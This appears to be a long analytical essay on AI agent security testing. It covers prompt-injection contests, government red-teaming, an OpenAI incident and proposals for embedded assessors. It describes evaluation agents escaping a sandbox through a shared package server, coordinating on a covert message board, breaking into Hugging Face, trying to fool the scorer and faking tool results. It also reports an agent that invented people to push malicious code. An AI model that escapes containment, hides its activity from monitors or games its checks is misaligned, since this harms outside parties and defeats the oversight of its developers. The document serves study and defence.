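A buyer who saw only the 11 per cent figure would have underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker about sevenfold. Fixed tests tend to underestimate this risk because developers can see the published attacks and train their models to resist them. The 81 per cent figure covers only the best new attack on one model with simulated tools. CAISI does not report how long the red-teamers needed, so readers can't estimate the effort required to match that result.

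CAISI also examined five harmful tasks separately. Their average success rate was 57 per cent, but the tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing files for ransom. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and serious consequences. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still guard against it because the harm would be great.

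The team then tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had the same 57 per cent chance on each independent attempt, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80 per cent result suggests that the agent resisted some attacks almost always and others only by luck, a difference that cannot be seen from a single attempt.

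### The Gray Swan contest

In the hijacking study, government specialists tested one model. Late in 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to attack 13 leading models in a contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

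*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The contest lasted three weeks, with prizes totalling $40,000. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a file.

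In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The refund agent, for example, would have to pay out the wrong sum and then tell the shop that everything was in order. Users mostly read only the final reply, so such an attack may go unnoticed for some time.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate amounts to roughly 60 successes in about 12,000 attempts, spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

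These figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and roughly half of those were also hidden well enough to count. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant to a shop that mainly wants to know whether money would leave its account. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions.

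More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rates with models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found only a weak relationship, which could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had similar scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Success rates were more closely related to the model's family and training.

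After the contest, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who tries attacks on a weak model may therefore learn very little about a strong one.

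A single participant wrote a group of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think such attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions. They therefore also recommend limits outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted material from influencing its choice of actions.

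They also argue that a fixed benchmark is especially unsuitable for security, citing research in which attackers who adapted their methods beat defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. They plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios and current models. Their own collection of successful attacks will also become less reliable as a test. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, so later models may do better only because developers have trained on them.

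### Objections to contests

Critics can object that contests reward volume, since prizes and free attempts encourage people to send thousands of variations. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. In the later contest, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and a participant who repeated one approach many times could shift the overall rate. The resulting percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a real attack would work.

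The comparison between models is more reliable. Most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear connection between the number of attackers and the success rate. The ranking also stayed largely stable during the contest. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not deliberately go easy on a favourite. The random names matter because Anthropic, whose model had the lowest rate, proposed the contest and commented on its design, and several other developers took part in the work.

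Real attackers can also make many attempts. The IBM team found that an attacker could privately test attacks on the GitHub assistant until one worked. In the contest, participants kept succeeding against every model at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

The simulated tools are a more serious problem. Some tool responses came from a language model or a prepared script instead of working software. The coding scenarios, which used transcripts from real coding agents, had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5 per cent, against 4.8 per cent for scenarios with tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that realism explains part of the gap, so the contest probably overstates how often models obey planted instructions. It also does not measure what an attacker could reach afterwards. Simulated tools lack the software flaws of real ones, so nobody in the contest could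 have built an attack like CAISI's on ChatGPT agent.

The results also do not apply directly to any one deployed product. Participants could read the conversation before attacking and knew which action to aim for. The organisers asked developers to turn off the filters that some of them normally run in front of their models, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that customers can switch on. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one chance. However, participants could not carry an attack over several exchanges, which might work better.

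A contest can help a buyer choose a model, but the security of her own agent depends on permissions, approval steps and connections that the contest did not include, so she needs a test of that agent. CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent, by contrast, showed what could happen in one real product but gave no basis for comparing it with others.

Gray Swan has since moved closer to real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, states that the contest continued through August 2026 with both governments' institutes as partners. It also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software around the model in agents that customers use. That should answer part of the objection about simulated tools. Reflection, a sponsor, calls the new contest the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind but gives no results.

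### Government tests in 2026

MeriTalk reports that in 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow more tests, but the public will learn only what CAISI or the companies publish.

Some of the government testing published that year measured how well an agent can attack other systems rather than whether an outsider can hijack it. According to TechInformed, government evaluators found that Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their practice network had a route deliberately built in for the attacker and no defenders to interrupt it. The result is useful to companies assessing what might attack them, but a shop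 considering Kimi K3 for its refund agent would learn almost nothing from it about whether a doctored receipt could hijack that agent.

Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes an evaluation that the UK institute ran 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. The agents had to complete a hacking exercise on a practice network, but in 10 runs they took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

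In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left account details in public, and agents in later runs found and used them.

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could fetch their own tools, as a real attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes the institute calling these conditions "deliberately permissive". Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the route to the internet was open, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment.

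On 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. The institute reported no serious harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The IBM team had criticised two companies for leaving their agents' sandboxes open to the internet. The UK institute had opened the connection on purpose to make its test more realistic, which exposed people who had never agreed to take part.

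## OpenAI's July 2026 containment failure and the outside investigation

In July 2026, before the UK institute's tests that month, agents at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment the company had meant to keep closed, then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI and an outside team each published a report on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's report covers in more detail how the agents got out, while the outside team's focuses on how they behaved.

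### One server shared by many sandboxes

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

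Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, the sandboxes could reach a package server, a program that downloads software and stores copies of it. OpenAI ran this server itself, using JFrog's Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared the server and a single login. An agent could reach the internet if it could make the server send a request on its behalf.

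Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on these. Instead, they looked for ways to cheat, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

### Warnings in May and June

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package server, asking for files they could not get. On 26 May, some of them reached the internet through the server. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had.

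On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and found the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

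Late on 4 July, the agents' constant activity brought the server down. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

### What the repair had and had not tested

OpenAI then built a new copy of the server. It removed the shared login from the research sandboxes, blocked the path agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

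The repair closed the route that OpenAI had found. OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new server, but it doesn't identify who made them. If staff were checking the repair, they learned only that the server refused three particular requests. If agents made the attempts, they were already looking for a new way out. OpenAI describes no wider test of the sandboxes' isolation before the restart.

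Such a test would have had to check whether anything inside a sandbox could reach the internet by any route. The agents reached it through a different flaw in the same server, one that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog had known about. Repeating June's attack exactly, the traditional way to verify a repair, would have been falsely reassuring because OpenAI had blocked that attack.

A software fix alone would not have stopped the messages. The agents set up a new message board using only the permissions they needed to install packages, and Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Rebuilding the server had wiped the old messages but had not changed what the agents had learned to do with it, and the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route existed.

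The restart's checks covered only the previous failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that when evaluations resumed, it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. It says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the board existed or why the messages mattered, although its responders had described the board on 27 June. The people in charge in July appear to have treated the outage as an ordinary break-in, in which closing the hole keeps the intruder out. But the intruder was the evaluation itself, so restarting it let the intruder back in.

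An outside tester with a diagram of the environment could have objected that an internet-connected package server was serving thousands of agents instructed to hack, and asked why the evaluation needed it. The tester could have done this without finding the new flaw, which might have taken more than a day or two to find. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from this environment.

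### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's servers process datasets, and began running their own code on those servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then cut off their access.

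Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned to its own research infrastructure, where they gained administrator control of a group of machines. That activity set off an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July investigators connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. It might have taken longer if the agents had stopped at Hugging Face.

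### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI hired outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, to help establish what had happened on its network. To assess the agents' behaviour, it turned to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI (2026) announced this work on 29 July and said the assessment would inform its own report.

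Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, as is its policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 at normal prices.

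OpenAI set the period under investigation to start when agents first gained administrator rights on the package server, on 26 June, and to end with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, on 13 July. Almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so they saw very little of the weeks in which OpenAI had received its warnings.

The two sides agreed on seven questions for the team to answer: which models took part, what instructions they received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

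The investigators could not run the internal model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could review what the model had done but could not change its instructions to see whether it behaved differently. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, so they had to request it and rely on what OpenAI's staff gave them.

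### Checking whether the records were complete

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this selection left out, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

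By then the team had submitted two drafts and warned in both that important events might be missing. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team already had some of these. When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they found the likely author of 99. They concluded that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, apart from some gaps where sandboxes had restarted or records had ended early.

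This is the most reassuring part of the investigation because it shows that an assessor who depends on the client for evidence can still test whether the client has supplied enough. The investigators could do so here by comparing the transcripts with a second record, the message board. The test could not reveal activity that left no trace on the board, and the team did find a small amount of communication elsewhere.

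### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group.

OpenAI's technical report mostly describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues give a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They then spent days trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to fail any agent that obtained its flag by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the agents gained nothing by attacking.

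OpenAI's shorter post also describes this worry about the scorer. The distinction matters because hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented an attack meant to fool the scorer. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying only on securing the test environment a "losing battle", because later agents with the same motives will be better at finding holes. She has a point, but July's environment is weak evidence for it, because its package server was an obvious place to look for a hole and OpenAI had already seen agents get through it.

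The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents' attempts to manipulate the record of their tool use succeeded. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The outside team found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a tool call appear to return something it had not. OpenAI may mean only that no agent altered earlier entries, and the outside team did not see that happen either, or it may be referring to different logs. The examples the team found were small and obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. An organisation that plans to rely on monitoring needs to know which explanation is right. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

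### Relying on AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

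Wijk and colleagues had the model search every transcript for each kind of behaviour they were looking for. They did not have time to fully review the results of some searches, including one for agents evading security checks. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they admit that they might not have noticed. According to Axios, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

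The broad findings do not depend heavily on the model's judgement. Anyone with the data can count messages, and the investigators read many messages and selected passages. The finer claims about the agents' motives, honesty and cooperation are less certain. Having another company's model do part of the reading would have been a useful check, though it would not have removed ordinary errors. The investigators do not explain why they did not do this.

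### What the report cannot certify

The agreed questions left out much of what a customer, a regulator or Hugging Face would want to know. Outside the scope were:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, including whether the filters it had switched off would have stopped the attack;
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems and anyone else's;
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work;
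- what agents had done during training since May, and their takeover of OpenAI's own machines after 13 July;
- whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

The report is therefore good evidence about how a large group of agents behaved during one week, but it cannot show that OpenAI's environment is now secure, that the company found everything its agents had touched, or that it was safe to resume evaluations. Although the investigation was independent, the outside investigators did not approve the repairs.

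OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also reports that the production version of its instructions and surrounding software made agents far less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, some of them preliminary, which it ran after it knew what had gone wrong. Because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, detecting it is probably an easier test than detecting a different one.

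OpenAI also says that two internal bodies, its safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, have reviewed the repairs. CrowdStrike is an outside firm that OpenAI credits with helping to validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and assisting its lawyers. OpenAI's report does not set out CrowdStrike's conclusions separately, so readers cannot tell which claims the firm checked.

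### Objections to the terms, and the investigators' defence

Critics called the team too small and the scope far too narrow. They were especially dismayed that nobody outside OpenAI had a mandate to study how agents became administrators of the company's own machines. They also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, because an investigation that relies on a participant's model would fail if that model were trying to protect other agents.

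OpenAI's control over publication drew the sharpest criticism. The company could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version contained more than 100, and it commented on emphasis and tone as well as facts. Some critics concluded that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could also choose not to invite the same people back. They wanted outsiders to have the powers of an air accident investigator, and wanted the law to grant those powers if companies would not.

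Wijk and colleagues say in the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Where OpenAI did remove something, the two sides tried to agree on a description of what was missing. Readers can therefore see some of the gaps, but they must trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators say they were aware that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. Although no money changed hands, METR could lose access to the next incident if it published a critical report on OpenAI. A definition of independence that considers only stakes in the system itself does not cover this interest.

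The team justifies accepting the terms by pointing to its early access. OpenAI was still investigating, so the team could question nine of its researchers and request more data while the company was gathering it. OpenAI gave the team over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited it back when the evidence was insufficient. On 3 August the team had offered to publish on the existing data, with its limits stated, and OpenAI could have accepted.

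Early access gave the public facts it probably would not otherwise have, including the number of altered transcripts. That justifies accepting poor terms once, if the alternative was no outside investigation, but not keeping them, because at each stage the team got only what OpenAI chose to provide. According to The Decoder, shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. If companies agreed to standing access in advance, investigators would also not have to negotiate the scope with a company in the middle of a crisis.

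### Misconfigured evaluations at other developers

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google also had problems with misconfigured evaluation environments, some of them run by an outside firm, Irregular. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also had incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute, which the company said were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

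OpenAI's agents had to discover new flaws to escape containment in July 2026, whereas an agent in a misconfigured environment may need only to follow its instructions. If the practice network is connected to the internet, an agent told to break into a target can end up attacking a real company. Better-behaved models might stop and ask, but testers measuring hacking ability have usually switched off some of the safeguards that would make them do so.

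Hiring an outside firm doesn't settle who is responsible for containment. The developer may assume that the specialists have sealed their own test network, while the firm may assume that the developer has told it everything the model can do. The written scope should name who will check the isolation from inside the sandbox before the run starts, preferably someone who did not build it. It should also name who will watch outgoing traffic and have the authority to stop the run.

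An outside firm that lets an agent escape has much the same reason as a developer to describe the failure narrowly. The client may too, because it chose the firm and supplied the model. Neither should make the final judgment about what happened, so a contract for this kind of testing should specify in advance who else will investigate.

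## Assessors placed inside the developer

METR and Redwood Research had to agree terms with OpenAI while the company was still working out what its agents had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, proposes that developers settle such terms beforehand and then keep independent assessors in-house. The assessors would usually work in the developer's offices and have much the same access as an employee to its internal systems, staff and documents.

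Outside evaluators of leading models seldom get this much access. Typically they send prompts to a copy of the model over the internet and study its replies, so they learn what the model can do but little about the servers, credentials and monitoring around it. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on the agents a developer runs internally to write code, run experiments, and train or check other models. These agents may have fewer guardrails than the products customers use, and some may also have access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

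The practice is new. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's monitoring of its own agents and found new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic fixed. The six-day investigation at OpenAI is the only other completed example that Charnock and colleagues cite.

### What an insider can check

The proposal covers how a developer monitors its agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. Assessing the restrictions is closest to a conventional security assessment, but as far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried it with embedded assessors. Their list of things to examine is therefore untested, and assessors may find parts of it harder to carry out than expected.

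An assessor working on the developer's premises can start with the sandboxes, by putting a capable model inside one that the developer really uses and instructing it to get out. The test shows whether the model escaped, by what route, and how long the developer took to notice. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to attack the services that sandboxes depend on, such as the package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. A remote tester would have to work on a replica, with no good way to check that it matched the original. A replica built for one tester might well leave out the detail that mattered in July, that many sandboxes shared one server.

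Some agents may have no sandbox. Anthropic reports that it isolates only some of its internal agents. An assessor inside the company can read the rules for which agents to isolate, check whether staff follow them, and ask what the other agents can access. Remote testers would not know which agents to ask about.

An assessor with access to the developer's activity logs can check them for gaps by having an agent carry out a known series of actions and looking for each one in the log. Charnock and colleagues estimated that around 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the July transcripts. A remote tester cannot find such gaps because she sees the replies to her prompts but not the developer's record of them.

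Access records list the systems and data each agent can reach. Assessors inside the developer can compare these records with the agent's task to find access it does not need. A test from outside shows only what the agent did during the test, and an agent that behaved well for a week may have had credentials for a production database the whole time.

Permission settings determine which tools and websites an agent may use. Some developers also run a policy engine, software that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. A remote tester can discover by trial that an action is blocked, but she has to guess the rule and may miss its exceptions. Unlike her, an assessor inside the developer can see the history of the settings, including who approved each increase in an agent's permissions and why. The assessor could find, for example, that somebody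 widened the permissions for a demonstration and never reversed the change.

Compute, the processing power that models run on, is on the list because an agent that obtained extra compute could keep working without anyone knowing. Assessors would test whether an agent can get compute that nobody granted it, and whether the developer's usage records reveal it. METR has found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use. Outsiders can't run these tests because the accounts and records are internal.

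These controls matter most when monitoring fails, and a high figure for monitoring coverage can hide a failure. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the July cybersecurity evaluations. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that assessors check which traffic the monitors cover, how often they miss bad behaviour, and whether a person reviews their warnings in time to act.

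To assess a model's behaviour, the assessors would examine versions saved during training as well as the finished one. In one study of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. Troubling behaviour can also appear partway through training and then stop being visible, so a tester who receives only the final version might never learn of it.

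### The terms of the arrangement

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. One is what to examine, for which they treat the three areas as a minimum and would later add others, such as the protection of model weights.

Under the proposal, assessors would combine access to systems, conversations with staff and review of documents. For example, a policy may state that every agent runs in a sandbox, an engineer may mention an exception, and inspecting the system can show whether the exception exists. Assessors should have the same access as the developer's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers, and the developer should explain any refusal. Live tests can set off false alarms, so the proposal suggests labelling the assessors' traffic so that staff can filter it out. Labelling would spoil any test of how staff respond, so assessors would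 also need some unlabelled runs that only a few people knew about.

The third question is how long assessors should stay. A fixed period is easy to plan, but it may end before important questions are answered. At OpenAI, the investigators got six days instead of the planned two only because the company agreed. A flexible review would continue until it met criteria set in advance. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their agents and permissions so often that any finding soon goes out of date, and because assessors who stay can see whether a repair still works months later. They would accept repeated flexible reviews as a stopgap where there are too few people for a continuous presence.

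The timing of reviews matters mainly when assessors come and go. If the developer picks the time, it may choose one when it expects good results. A regular schedule gives it time to tidy up beforehand. Reviews triggered by an incident or a major change depend on the developer to report the trigger. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but visitors need vetting, equipment and supervision, which are hard to arrange without notice. For now, the team has chosen a regular schedule with extra reviews after serious events. It does not recommend surprise inspections, though assessors who already have desks and laptops at the developer could do them fairly easily.

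The fifth question concerns the contract, which should set out access rights, the handling of sensitive information, safeguards for the assessors' independence, and legal protection. That protection would include a promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract should also preserve the assessors' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

The options for publication are to release nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. A bare statement could mislead, because readers may take a company's participation as a sign that it passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, covering the evidence, its limits and any recommendations the developer has yet to address. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would say whether a removal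 affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response. They also consider an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication, which might persuade more companies to take part. Their recommendations rightly leave it out, because such a clause would mean the public saw mostly the reports that companies liked.

Assessors also need somewhere to take a serious concern. The team proposes that assessors go first to a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, and then to the board or another oversight body if the concern is grave or remains unresolved. The team would add a route to government later, since that would be hard to establish while participation is voluntary. It does not define how serious a concern must be to reach the board. An escalation rule would have helped OpenAI in June only if its on-call responders had recognised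 how serious the agents' use of the package server was.

### The costs, and how other industries handle them

Developers' most obvious worry is that assessors on the premises may overhear conversations or see systems outside their scope, and that what they learn could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that remote access has its own risks, because a developer has to expose credentials over the internet and trust the assessor's network. Inspectors in other fields already work under tight limits. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in secured offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors may visit only agreed points within a nuclear facility, and the state can send its own representatives with them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor.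 With strict enough terms, an assessor might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival at once.

Legal exposure is harder to address, because a court may order the disclosure of a failure once an assessor has written it down. In the US, a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors warn the developer of any legal demand and seek confidential treatment, but they accept that developers will have to bear much of the risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find such failures. A company's best reason to accept an assessment would then be the credibility it gains, which may be small if customers do not distinguish between assessed and unassessed developers.

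Developers also have to vet the assessors, equip them and answer their questions. The team expects this to be like hiring new employees, and suggests standard contracts and a single person to coordinate the work. They point out that incidents burden developers too. OpenAI said the July incident temporarily slowed its model development. But nobody knows whether an embedded assessor would have prevented it.

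The shortage of qualified people is a greater obstacle, and it also makes it harder to keep assessors independent. Assessors who spend years beside the same colleagues may soften their judgments, or hope for a job with their host. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised, and nuclear inspectors rotate between sites. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar measures, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. But rotation requires replacements and loses what each assessor has learned about the developer's systems, while waiting periods make the job less attractive. As a fallback, they suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the developer review the findings. They hope that demand will eventually draw more people into the field.

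The comparison with government inspectors supports the practical case for embedding assessors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the main US regulator of national banks keeps examiners permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Both plants and banks have operated with outsiders seeing their secrets. But these inspectors work for the state, and the law requires operators to admit them. An embedded assessor enters at the developer's invitation, and a developer that dislikes the findings can decline to renew the arrangement.

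### Levels of assurance and minimum conditions

Eight months before this proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggested four AI Assurance Levels for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas lower-level audits support conclusions mainly about a particular system. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company.

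Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. The leading companies should soon reach level 2, where assessors see more confidential information, rely less on company statements and take a wider view of the organisation's risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Employee-like access should help an assessment reach level 2 but does not guarantee it. An assessor who examines only one monitoring system has a narrow view, however deep her access, and one who must ask staff to fetch the data still depends on the company's account of what exists. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change. A quarterly report on an agent's permissions could then expire when the developer gives the agent a new tool, rather than remain in use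 until the next report.

The two papers endorse the same idea, but not independently. Four of Charnock's co-authors also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did three people from METR, which would carry out such work.

The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for their credibility. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. The investigation at OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting the condition on editorial control because the company had redaction rights. An assessor could meet all these conditions and still see very little, so the conditions need to be combined with a right of access.

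### What the companies promised and what has begun

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a team with ongoing, employee-like access that would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei wants developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and argues that outsiders would need this access to verify any promise to do so. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same", with details to follow. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

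Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the access had started. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. The architecture exclusion could matter because Charnock and colleagues propose testing whether a change of architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

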